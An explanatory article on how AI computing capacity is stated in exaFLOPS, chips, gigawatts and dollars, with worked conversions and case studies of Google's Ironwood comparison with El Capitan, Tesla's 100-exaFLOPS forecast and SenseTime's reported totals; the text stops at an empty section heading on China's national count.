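# Computing capacity at AI companies: how it is measured, disclosed and planned

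## What computing capacity is and the units used to state it

Computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that a set of computer chips can do in a given time. AI companies need it for training, which builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers against a large body of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Companies run them on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA but sometimes in-house designs such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of these chips. Total capacity is often stated in equivalents of the H100, an NVIDIA chip. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

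Companies state their computing capacity as a speed (in exaFLOPS), a number of chips, electrical power (in gigawatts) or money. All four can describe the same machines, and converting between them is simple arithmetic. But each conversion requires an assumption, and a wrong one can make the result wrong by a factor of two, or occasionally fifty.

### Work and speed

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The number of FLOP measures the work in a computation, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine does that work. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s, and one zettaFLOPS is a thousand exaFLOPS. The capital S stands for "per second", but many writers also use "FLOPs" as the plural of FLOP, which causes a good deal of confusion. Training a model takes a certain amount of work, and the data centre's speed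 determines how long it takes. A machine that sustained one exaFLOPS for a day would do 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP.

Chip makers advertise peak speed, which assumes that every arithmetic unit on the chip is busy on every clock cycle. On real work, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so they run slower than the advertised peak.

### Precision and sparsity

Each chip has several peak speeds because its speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. FP64 means 64 bits per number, and FP16 means 16. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares precision to the choice between writing a sum of money to the cent and rounding it to "$15 billion". One of NVIDIA's two FP8 formats uses one bit for the sign, four for the scale and three for the digits, so it can represent at most 256 values. In exchange for the lower precision,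 FP8 takes half the storage of FP16 and runs at twice the speed, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the H100.

Scientific simulations often need FP64, but neural networks tolerate much lower precision. Pilz and colleagues describe a shift from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s, and then towards 8-bit. In its *Methodology*, a guide to its database of AI data centres, Epoch AI says it believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers. This is an informed guess, since developers usually don't disclose the precision they use. Epoch AI expects inference to use even smaller formats.

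Sparsity can separately double a chip's stated throughput. Since the A100, NVIDIA has included a feature that lets a chip skip zeros when they follow a particular pattern in a model's numbers, halving the time the work takes. Sparse figures on the specification sheet count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, while dense figures exclude them. Most AI work does not use the feature, and Epoch AI halves sparse figures before using them.

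### A worked example: 100,000 H100 chips

The example below is a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built, reached that size in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The speeds per chip come from NVIDIA's published specification for the SXM version of the H100, which is used in large AI servers. One exaFLOPS is a million teraFLOPS.

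| Format | Listed speed per chip (teraFLOPS) | Dense speed per chip (teraFLOPS) | 100,000 chips, dense (exaFLOPS) | 100,000 chips, sparse (exaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 | 67 | 6.7 | none listed |
| FP16 | 1,979 | 989.5 | 99 | 198 |
| FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 198 | 396 |

All three rows refer to the chip's Tensor Cores, its dedicated units for multiplying grids of numbers. Without them, the FP64 speed drops to 34 teraFLOPS per chip, or 3.4 exaFLOPS for the cluster. NVIDIA explains in a footnote to the datasheet that the listed FP16 and FP8 speeds assume sparsity and halve without it. The white paper shows the same halving, with rounded pre-release figures of 2,000 teraFLOPS sparse and 1,000 dense for FP16, and 4,000 sparse and 2,000 dense for FP8.

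The same 100,000 H100 SXM chips can accurately be rated at 7 or 396 exaFLOPS, a 59-fold spread, depending on the number format and whether the figure assumes sparsity. Their rating is 198 exaFLOPS for both sparse FP16 and dense FP8. A reader who took "198 exaFLOPS of FP16" to be a dense figure would infer 200,000 chips, twice the real number. The NVL version of the H100 is about 16 percent slower than the SXM at FP8, so 100,000 of them come to 167 dense exaFLOPS.

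The spread has widened with newer hardware. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 GPUs of its latest chip, Rubin, as a 2-zettaFLOPS machine, measured at sparse FP4. The same site does 1.4 zettaFLOPS at dense FP4, 700 exaFLOPS at dense FP8 and 160 exaFLOPS at dense FP16. At FP64, based on the speed of a single chip, it would reach about 1.3 exaFLOPS, roughly 1,500 times less than NVIDIA's figure. On Rubin, sparse FP4 is only 1.4 times as fast as dense FP4, while FP8 is more than four times as fast as FP16, so the rule that sparsity and each step down in precision double the speed fails here too. Anyone converting a figure has to look up the speeds of the particular chip.

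### The H100 equivalent

Counting chips avoids the precision problem, but chips differ in speed. The usual solution is to convert the count to H100 equivalents (H100e) by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak dense speed on 8-bit numbers and dividing by the H100's speed, 1,979 teraFLOPS.

For example, NVIDIA lists 720 petaFLOPS of FP8 for a GB200 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs. That is 10 petaFLOPS per GPU, or 5 after halving to remove the effect of sparsity. Each GPU therefore counts as 2.53 H100e, the value in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The same calculation gives 8.8 H100e for a Rubin GPU and 0.66 for Amazon's Trainium2.

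The word "chip" can mean one GPU or a superchip containing two. NVIDIA joins pairs of Blackwell GPUs to an ordinary processor and sells the combination as a GB200 superchip, so a rack holds 36 superchips but 72 GPUs. "50,000 GB200s" could therefore mean 126,000 H100e if it refers to GPUs, or 253,000 if it refers to superchips. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but it still cross-checks each case.

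The H100e measures only arithmetic speed. Its most serious omission is memory, because a chip running a large model for users (inference) often spends more time fetching numbers than multiplying them. Pilz and colleagues cite NVIDIA's H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but matches it on some inference work because its memory is fast. They recommend comparing systems by FLOP/s for training and by memory bandwidth (bytes moved per second) for inference. The two comparisons can differ substantially. A Rubin GPU, for example, has 8.8 times the H100's arithmetic speed but only 5.7 times its memory bandwidth.

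Networking and software are also not counted. Training spreads one job over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave chips idle. Fixing this is fairly cheap. Pilz and colleagues estimate that new networking costs 10 to 20 percent of the system's total. The effect of software is harder to quantify. They cite the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which judged AMD's MI300X less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, although the MI300X has a higher peak speed.

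When Epoch AI estimates how much capacity a developer "uses", it means the capacity available to that developer. It does not model how often the chips sit idle, so an unused chip counts in full.

Peak ratios can also understate progress. Citing SemiAnalysis benchmarks from April 2026, NVIDIA puts the cost of inference on its B200, a Blackwell chip, at 2 cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, roughly a short word), against 9 cents on the H100. The costs differ by a factor of 4.5, while the chips' peak FP8 speeds differ by less than a factor of three. The two tests ran different software, which may explain part of the cost gap. The H100e remains a reasonable measure of potential for training but is a rough one for inference.

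### Power: from the chip to the whole site

Investors and grid operators care about capacity stated as electrical power, and the figure depends on which equipment is counted. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. NVIDIA's server for it holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts for each chip with its share of the processors, memory and fans. Epoch AI estimates that network switches and management machines outside the servers add about 14 percent, which brings the total to roughly 1,450 watts per chip. This is IT power, the draw of all the computing equipment. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

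Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Operators normally report it as an average over a period such as a year, but the relevant ratio for capacity is the one at peak, which is somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest owners of data centres, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. Across the 96 sites in its database, it counts 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

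The cluster of 100,000 H100s thus needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, 128 megawatts with the servers, 145 megawatts of IT power, and between 174 and 203 megawatts of facility power. Pilz and colleagues instead multiply chip power by 2.03 to cover the rest of the equipment and then by an average PUE, 1.12 for 2024, which gives 159 megawatts. Epoch AI's later version of that method reduces the 2.03 to 1.82, which lowers the total to 143 megawatts. That figure is probably too low, because 1.82 is almost exactly the ratio of server power to chip power and so seems to omit equipment outside the servers.

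In newer systems, the chips still account for less than half of the facility's power. According to Epoch AI's figures for the GB200, peak facility power is 2.44 times the power of the GPUs, so the GPUs use 41 percent of the total.

All of these are capacities. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database consume, on average, 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Estimating a fleet's size from its electricity bill therefore gives a smaller figure than estimating it from nameplate capacity.

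To turn gigawatts into chips, divide the IT power by the IT watts per chip, then adjust for speed:

**H100e = (IT watts ÷ IT watts per chip) × (dense FP8 speed of the chip ÷ 1,979 teraFLOPS)**

"IT watts per chip" includes the chip's share of the server and of the other IT equipment. One gigawatt of H100s, at 1,453 watts each, comes to 688,000 H100e. One gigawatt of GB200s, at 2,090 watts per GPU, comes to 478,000 GPUs, which count as 1.21 million H100e. At NVIDIA's stated density for Rubin, a gigawatt would come to about 3.5 million H100e, assuming the 100 megawatts in NVIDIA's figure is IT power. Chip generation therefore matters more than anything else in converting gigawatts to H100e. A company that doubles its gigawatts while replacing old chips with new ones may at least quadruple its computing capacity.

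If the stated gigawatts are facility power, they must first be divided by the PUE. At a PUE of 1.4, the gigawatt of GB200s falls to 865,000 H100e. Companies often don't specify which kind of power they mean, and OpenAI did not for its gigawatt figures. The overhead for equipment outside the servers is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts a 90 percent range of 1.00 to 1.35 around the factor of 1.14.

### Money

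Dollars can be converted to computing capacity using either purchase or rental prices. For a purchase, Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. At that rate, the 100,000-H100 cluster would cost $5.5 billion, including $3.8 billion for equipment. Pilz and colleagues used chip prices to estimate that the hardware at Colossus cost $7 billion when it had 200,000 chips, or $3.5 billion per 100,000. The two equipment estimates are close, but that may be partly chance, since Pilz and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of three in either direction on any single system.

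A year's spending on rented computing, divided by the hourly price of an H100e times the 8,760 hours in a year, gives the number of H100e rented. A billion dollars a year pays for 57,000 H100e at $2 an hour. At $1.34, Epoch AI's central estimate of what Meta paid at the end of 2025, it pays for 85,000. Long contracts, Google's and Amazon's cheaper in-house chips and the general fall in prices all lower the hourly price, and the contracts are mostly private.

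### What the figure covers

A capacity figure can describe the installed stock, which is everything in place on a given date, or the additions during a year. The two are easy to confuse in a fast-growing industry because they are similar in size. If a fleet triples in a year, two-thirds of its chips at the end of the year arrived during that year. Annual spending can also mislead because it reflects the average fleet over the year, which for a growing company is much smaller than the fleet in December.

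Sales run ahead of both because chip makers book revenue on delivery, and the chips must then be assembled, shipped and installed. Epoch AI puts this deployment lag at between half a quarter and two quarters. The cloud company CoreWeave once disclosed that installation took about three months, and had cut that to weeks by late 2025. If a fleet triples every year, a lag of one quarter means that only 76 percent of the chips sold so far are running.

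Ownership matters because much of the industry rents its chips. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, run almost entirely on chips owned by other companies, so adding the owners' totals to the developers' totals counts many chips twice. In Epoch AI's data, for example, SpaceXAI appears as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Chips are harder to assign when a cloud company uses its own machines to sell access to a developer's model, because the capacity serves the developer's product but may be outside the developer's control. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this capacity could shift its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent.

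A total also gives little information about how a company divides its capacity between training and inference. The same chips can often do either, and a company with many users may have less capacity left to train its next model than a smaller rival has. The table below shows how to convert each kind of disclosure, using the 100,000-H100 cluster as the example.

| Disclosure | Conversion to H100e | Assumption needed | The 100,000-H100 cluster |
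|---|---|---|---|
| ExaFLOPS | Restate as dense FP8, then divide by 1,979 teraFLOPS | Precision; dense or sparse | 6.7 to 396 exaFLOPS |
| Chips | Multiply by the chip's speed relative to an H100 | Chip model; GPUs or superchips | 100,000 chips |
| Gigawatts | Divide by IT watts per chip, then multiply by relative speed | IT or facility power; mix of chips | 0.145 GW of IT power, or 0.17 to 0.20 GW of facility power |
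| Dollars | Purchase: divide by cost per watt, then treat as gigawatts. Rent: divide yearly spending by hourly price × 8,760 | Purchase or rent; cost per watt or hourly price | $5.5 billion to build, or $1.75 billion a year to rent at $2 an hour |

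## Two exaFLOPS claims: Google's Ironwood pod and Tesla's 2023 forecast

Companies that state their capacity in exaFLOPS often leave out the precision or put it in the small print. In April 2025, Google announced that a machine made of its new Ironwood chips had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the top-ranked supercomputer. At equal precision, the Ironwood machine has about half El Capitan's power. In June 2023, Tesla published a chart projecting that it would have 100 exaFLOPS by October 2024. Whether Tesla reached that figure depends on which number format it meant, which it did not make clear.

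### How Google arrived at 24 times

Ironwood is the seventh generation of Google's TPU. A fast dedicated network joins up to 9,216 of the chips into a pod that can work as one machine. The announcement, Google's *Ironwood* (2025), gives a peak speed of 4,614 teraFLOPS per chip and 42.5 exaFLOPS per pod, against 1.7 exaFLOPS for El Capitan. The pod figure is arithmetically correct, since 9,216 chips at 4,614 teraFLOPS each give 42.52 exaFLOPS. That is 24.4 times El Capitan's more exact score of 1.742 exaFLOPS.

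The passage that makes the comparison omits the numerical precision, and "FP8" appears only in the captions of the charts below it. A year later, Google engineers Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) listed the pod at 42.5 exaFLOPS for 8-bit numbers and 21.3 for 16-bit ones in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. If those are dense figures, as seems likely, each chip counts as 2.33 H100e and a pod as about 21,500.

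El Capitan's 1.742 exaFLOPS, by contrast, is a measured speed on Linpack, the benchmark used for TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. In the benchmark, the machine, which is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, solves a very large set of linear equations using FP64 numbers. Solving *n* equations takes about two-thirds of *n*³ operations, and dividing that count by the running time gives the speed. For example, a problem with 25 million unknowns takes about 10^22 operations, which El Capitan would complete in about 100 minutes at its measured speed.

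Google therefore compared a theoretical peak with a measured result, and 8-bit arithmetic with 64-bit arithmetic. Both choices favour the pod, the second one greatly. The 500 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list total 19.57 exaFLOPS on Linpack, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), so by the same method a single pod would have more than twice the performance of the entire list.

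### The comparison at equal precision

Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform, a trade publication on supercomputing, redid the comparison within days. El Capitan's 44,544 AMD MI300A chips can also do low-precision arithmetic. In extracts quoted in TechRadar's *Google says its AI behemoth is 24x faster* (2025), he puts El Capitan's peak at 87.36 exaFLOPS at FP8 precision and calls Google's comparison "perfectly silly".

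| What the comparison uses | Ironwood pod (exaFLOPS) | El Capitan (exaFLOPS) | Pod relative to El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's choice: FP8 peak against FP64 Linpack | 42.5 | 1.742 | 24.4 times |
| FP8 peak on both sides | 42.5 | 87.4 | 0.49 times |
| 16-bit peak on both sides | 21.3 | 43.7 | 0.49 times |

El Capitan's FP8 peak is 50 times its Linpack score. Google's method would thus make El Capitan 50 times as powerful as itself.

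ITdaily's *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips* gets nearly the same answer. It multiplies AMD's specification of 1.96 petaFLOPS per chip by a slightly lower count of 43,808 chips, which gives at least 85 exaFLOPS. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both depend on AMD's published speed, but they agree on the only input that could change the ranking.

ITdaily also warns against multiplying El Capitan's FP64 score by eight to compare it with the pod's FP8 figure, on the grounds that FP64 numbers have eight times as many bits. That calculation gives about 14 exaFLOPS and leaves the pod three times ahead. It fails because chip designers give low-precision arithmetic much more of the chip than the bit count alone would suggest. On the H100, dense FP8 is about 30 times as fast as FP64.

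Google's published figures are not enough to make the reverse comparison, at peak FP64. Jouppi and colleagues list only 16-bit and 8-bit speeds for Ironwood, and ITdaily expects it would do poorly on Linpack.

El Capitan leads because it has almost five times as many chips, though an Ironwood chip is 2.35 times as fast at FP8 as one of El Capitan's MI300As. El Capitan draws 29.7 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware, and a pod draws 10 megawatts, according to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025), so the pod has about 1.4 times El Capitan's FP8 speed per megawatt. The comparison is rough, because El Capitan's power figure comes from a Linpack run and the pod's is a round number, but Google could reasonably have claimed that its pod was more efficient.

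The Next Platform estimates, however, that a pod costs more per teraFLOPS at 16 bits than El Capitan, at $21 compared with $14. It puts the cost of building a pod at $445 million and El Capitan at $600 million. The pod estimate is less reliable because Google was renting out its TPUs rather than selling them, so they had no market price.

### What can be defended in Google's choice

Google had good reason to quote FP8, because neural networks tolerate low precision and hardly anyone would train or run a language model in FP64. In the FP8 format that stores a number's digits in three bits, the closest value to π is 3.25. An error that large would ruin many physical simulations, but it is acceptable for much of the work in a neural network.

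Neural networks need range, the ability to represent both very large and very small numbers. Jouppi and colleagues explain that Google designed its own 16-bit format, BF16, for this reason. BF16 uses eight bits for the scale and seven for the digits, whereas ordinary FP16 uses five and ten. Many later, narrower formats also favour range. A Linpack score would therefore be a very poor measure of how well a pod trains a model.

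None of this justifies using a Linpack score for El Capitan. The machine also has a result on HPL-MxP, a variant of Linpack that does most of its arithmetic at low precision and then refines the answer until it is as accurate as an FP64 calculation. HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* gives that score as 16.7 exaFLOPS, almost ten times the ordinary Linpack result. The pod's peak is 2.5 times the HPL-MxP score, though this still compares a peak with a measurement.

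Even measured results can rank two machines differently at different precisions. In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine took first place from El Capitan with 2.198 exaFLOPS on Linpack. LineShine has only general-purpose processors, and Tom's Hardware reports that it runs only 3.6 times faster in mixed precision, which comes to about 7.9 exaFLOPS. El Capitan is about twice as fast at low precision, although LineShine is faster for FP64 simulations.

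El Capitan was also an odd comparison for an AI machine. Google called it the world's largest supercomputer, but the TOP500 list includes only systems with a submitted Linpack result, and most large AI data centres have none. The 100,000 H100s that xAI had running by September 2024 have a dense FP8 peak of 198 exaFLOPS, more than four and a half times that of an Ironwood pod. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the list's organisers acknowledging that growth has shifted to "AI factories".

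A change of precision also inflates Google's comparison of Ironwood with its own earlier chips. Google advertises a 3,600-fold increase in pod performance since the TPU v2 of 2017, but this compares Ironwood's FP8 speed with the TPU v2's BF16 speed, because the older chip had no 8-bit mode. With both at BF16, the increase is about 1,800-fold. This comparison is easier to defend than the one with El Capitan, because users who can switch to 8-bit numbers do get the full gain, and Jouppi and colleagues give both figures for the individual chip (100-fold and 50-fold).

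### Peak and delivered performance

Even after correcting for precision, both figures are theoretical peaks. The share of its peak that a machine reaches depends heavily on the job. Linpack is favourable because it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, and LineShine reached about 80 percent of its peak on it, according to TOP500 (2026). El Capitan reached only 17.41 petaFLOPS on HPCG, a benchmark that spends most of its time moving data to and from memory. That is one percent of its Linpack score, on the same hardware and at the same precision. A new run in late 2025 raised El Capitan's Linpack score slightly, to 1.809 exaFLOPS, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025).

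For AI training, the usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). It counts the operations that the model strictly needs and divides them by what the chips could have done at peak in the same time:

**MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s**

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as processing the token. The total is six operations per parameter per token, plus a smaller term that grows with the length of the text.

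A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 420 billion operations per token. If a cluster of H100s processes 940 tokens per second per chip, each chip does 395 teraFLOPS of useful work. That is 40 percent of the chip's dense FP16 peak, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40 percent.

Utilisation depends on the peak it is measured against. The same 395 teraFLOPS is 20 percent of the H100's dense FP8 peak and 10 percent of its sparse FP8 peak. If a company quotes its capacity in sparse FP8 but its utilisation against dense FP16, multiplying the two would overstate its delivered performance by a factor of four.

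Recently reported MFUs are mostly well below 40 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI lab Reflection, gives an MFU of 21 percent for steady running in the main phase of training and 18 percent on average, both against the dense 16-bit peak. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token, and only those count towards the operations. Training on 23.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, excluding the smaller term that depends on text length. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do that in a little over nine hours at its dense FP16 peak, but would need 52 hours at 18 percent. In practice it would probably take longer, because larger clusters lose more time to communication.

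*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week review of large clusters inside NVIDIA. Training MFU averaged about 20 percent, while engineers consider 35 to 50 percent healthy, according to the paper. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU.

Some of those reports were wrong. One job on 288 GPUs had a reported figure of 54 percent, among the best in the fleet, but the chips' counters showed 26 percent because the software had miscounted the operations that the model's unusual design required. Pedersen and colleagues propose measuring utilisation from the hardware instead. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are busy by the ratio of the chip's actual clock speed to its maximum. In controlled tests, their measure came within about two percentage points of the true MFU after a correction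 for padding. Across 608 real training jobs, its correlation with reported MFU was 0.78, and part of the disagreement came from errors in the reported figures. Outsiders can't check the MFU in a company's technical report against these counters, so it deserves some caution.

The lowest recent MFU figure is xAI's. In 2026 The Information reported, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, that the company had about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs and an MFU of around 11 percent. At that rate the fleet does as much useful work as 137,500 of the same chips at 40 percent. A researcher at a rival firm called 11 percent "appallingly low", but also said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40 percent. The article attributes the low figure partly to chips sitting idle between experiments. MFU strictly describes a training job while it runs, so the 11 percent may combine slow jobs with idle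 machines, which have different remedies.

Google usually reports goodput, the share of a run's time spent on useful progress rather than on recovering from failures. Jouppi and colleagues give 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. That figure isn't comparable to an MFU of 20 or 40 percent, because goodput ignores how fast the chips work while the run is going. A run that loses only 7 percent of its time to failures can still use just a quarter of its peak speed. If interruptions explain the whole drop between Beam's two figures, from 21 to 18 percent, its goodput was about 86 percent.

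At 20 to 40 percent utilisation, an Ironwood pod would deliver 4 to 9 exaFLOPS in 16-bit training. The utilisation rates come from other companies, so this range is only illustrative, but it is probably a better guide to what a customer gets than Google's figure of 42.5 exaFLOPS.

### Tesla's 100 exaFLOPS

Tesla trains its driver-assistance software on video from its customers' cars. It had little hardware for this when it published its chart in June 2023. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, counted about 4,000 V100s and 16,000 A100s, the two generations of NVIDIA chip before the H100. At dense FP16 speeds of 125 teraFLOPS per V100 and 312 per A100, these chips totaled about 5.5 exaFLOPS. Reaching 100 exaFLOPS by October 2024 meant an 18-fold increase in 16 months. Patel and Kostovic expected more than tenfold growth in a year and a half.

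Tesla soon became less definite about the date. On an earnings call in July 2023, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company "may reach" 100 exaFLOPS of in-house training capability by the end of 2024, according to AIwire's *Tesla To Spend $1B on AI Supercomputer, Not Falling for LLMs* (2023).

Neither the chart's headline figure nor Musk's remark came with a number format. The best clue is a figure from the same weeks, when AIwire wrote that Tesla also planned to deploy 300,000 A100s by the end of 2024, in addition to its Dojo chips. At dense FP16, 300,000 A100s come to 94 exaFLOPS, close to the 100 exaFLOPS target, so the figure is almost certainly that same target counted in A100 equivalents, not a separate order of chips. The A100 cannot do FP8 arithmetic, so a fleet of A100s would naturally be totaled in 16-bit numbers. Tesla most likely meant 100 exaFLOPS of dense FP16.

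Byrne, in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*, read the 100 exaFLOPS differently, equating it with a little over 25,000 H100s. This is correct only at the H100's sparse FP8 speed of 3,958 teraFLOPS. Commentators who credit a cluster of 100,000 H100s with 400 exaFLOPS use the same speed, rounded up. At dense FP16, that cluster has 99 exaFLOPS, so Tesla's target would take about 101,000 H100s, four times Byrne's figure.

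### Whether Tesla met the target

Tesla's main addition was Cortex, a cluster of 50,000 H100s at its factory in Austin, Texas. Data Center Dynamics (2025) reports that Tesla completed it in the fourth quarter of 2024, behind schedule. In October, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said the chips were on track to be in place by the end of the month, so Cortex may have just met the chart's deadline.

However, the target covered all of Tesla's training capacity, and Cortex was only part of it. By early 2024, Tesla was measuring its capacity in H100 equivalents. *Elon Musk Says That Tesla’s AI Training Capacity Will Be Equivalent* (Saleem, 2024) reports that Musk expected about 85,000 by the end of the year. The table compares Cortex and Musk's figure with the target.

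| Reading of "100 exaFLOPS" | H100s needed | Cortex alone (exaFLOPS) | 85,000 H100 equivalents (exaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.5 million | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Dense FP16 | 101,000 | 49.5 | 84 |
| Sparse FP16 or dense FP8 | 50,500 | 99 | 168 |
| Sparse FP8 | 25,300 | 198 | 336 |

Cortex alone reached half the target at dense FP16, fell one percent short of it at dense FP8, and reached twice the target at sparse FP8. In the two FP8 rows, the last column is an upper limit because the total may include A100s, which can't run FP8.

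The 85,000 figure was a forecast, but Tesla's spending suggests that the company came fairly close. Taneja put total AI-related investment, including infrastructure, at more than $5 billion by early 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of about $5.5 billion per 100,000 H100s, a fleet of 85,000 would cost about $4.7 billion. This comparison is rough because Tesla's total also includes its in-house chips and older purchases at other prices.

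Tesla probably fell about 15 percent short of its target on the most likely reading, though it met the target on any FP8 reading. A 15 percent miss is a good result for a forecast that required 18-fold growth. Tesla could have made this much easier to see by adding "dense FP16" to the chart.

All of these figures are peak speeds. Patel and Kostovic note that the image-recognition networks Tesla relied on use GPUs very poorly during training, so the speed Tesla actually got may have been an unusually small share of the peak. They saw this as the best argument for Tesla to design its own chip.

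### What became of Dojo

That chip was the D1, the basis of Tesla's Dojo supercomputer. Tesla packed 25 D1s into a unit the size of a silicon wafer to move data between them quickly, but attached no memory directly to the chips. Patel and Kostovic thought the design suited image networks but would be useless for large language models, which constantly fetch data from memory. Technical problems delayed the start of volume production from 2022 to mid-2023.

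Musk was lukewarm about Dojo on the July 2023 call, saying that with enough NVIDIA GPUs "we might not need Dojo", as quoted by Hetzner (2023) in *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion*. A year later, he predicted that the first Dojo would provide roughly 8,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2024, in a post shown in 3DTested's *Elon Musk reveals photos of Dojo D1 Supercomputer cluster* (2024). That is about 8 exaFLOPS at dense FP16, or 8 percent of the 100 exaFLOPS target. Some of the 2023 coverage, including Byrne's, had attributed that whole target to Dojo. Tesla's shareholder presentation for the fourth quarter of 2024 covered Cortex but did not mention Dojo.

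In 2025 Tesla disbanded the Dojo team. According to the Russian-language ITZine's *Tesla возобновляет разработку суперкомпьютера Dojo3 после паузы в проекте*, Musk explained the decision by saying that splitting the company's effort between two chip designs made no sense, and that the chips it was developing for its cars would also be good enough for training. Tesla cancelled the second Dojo before finishing it.

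In January 2026, Musk announced that work on a third Dojo would restart because the design of the AI5 car chip was in good shape, according to TechRadar's *'Tesla's chip game is no joke'* (2026). Tesla's plans from November 2026 drop the D1's approach to memory. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* describes the new training chip, the D3, as several smaller pieces of silicon in one package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, an arrangement that NVIDIA's and Google's chips already use.

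## China: SenseTime's running total and the national exaFLOPS count

SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed Chinese company that develops image recognition and generative AI, has reported its total computing capacity in FLOPS for more than three years. Its latest figure, from August 2026, is 48,000 petaFLOPS, or 48 exaFLOPS. The Chinese government publishes a similar figure for the country's total "intelligent computing power", which was 2,592 exaFLOPS at the end of September 2026. Both figures are probably for dense FP16. If so, SenseTime's fleet is equivalent to about 48,500 H100s and China's to about 2.6 million.

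### SenseTime's series

| Published | Total (petaFLOPS) | SenseTime's wording | Precision given | H100e at dense FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 5,000 | "computing power output" | none | 5,100 |
| March 2024 | 12,000 | "total computing power" | none | 12,100 |
| March 2025 | 23,000 | "operational computing power" | none | 23,200 |
| August 2025 | about 25,000 | "total compute" | none | 25,300 |
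| March 2026 | 40,400 | "total operational computing scale" | FP16 | 40,800 |
| August 2026 | 48,000 | "total deployed computing power" | none | 48,500 |

The total grew 9.6-fold in 41 months, or about 94 percent a year. It rose 9 percent between March and August 2025, then 62 percent over the next seven months.

SenseTime specified a precision, FP16, only in its 2025 results (SenseTime, 2026), but its other figures are very likely FP16 too. SenseTime said its 5,000 petaFLOPS in 2023 came from more than 27,000 GPUs, or at most 185 teraFLOPS each. The 45,000 GPUs it reported a year later average 267 teraFLOPS. Both averages fall between the dense FP16 speeds of the usual chips of the time, NVIDIA's V100 (125 teraFLOPS) and A100 (312 teraFLOPS). If the latest figure, 48,000 petaFLOPS, were FP8, it would equal only 24,300 H100e, and the fleet would have shrunk by 40 percent since March.

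The changes in wording matter more. "Operational" should mean machines in service, while "deployed", the word SenseTime (2026) used in August, could include machines that are installed but not yet running. The March 2026 total also refers to SenseCore, the company's computing platform, whereas the August total refers to the whole group. Some of the 19 percent rise between the two totals may therefore come from a wider definition.

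None of these totals is a count of the chips SenseTime owns. In March 2025 SenseTime described its capacity as a mix of its own data centre in Shanghai and an "operating business model", which presumably means running machines that belong to others. It has since launched a cluster in Saudi Arabia, so some of the capacity may be outside China.

On chip use, SenseTime's *Interim Report 2025* (2025) says only that idleness remains "at a low level" and that a cluster of roughly 5,000 Chinese-made chips ran at about 80 percent utilisation. The 80 percent figure probably measures the share of time or of chips in use, since it is too high to be an MFU given what other companies achieve. Output can also grow much faster than capacity. SenseTime's daily token volume in July 2026 was about 22 times that of a year earlier, on less than twice the computing power.

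### What the national count includes

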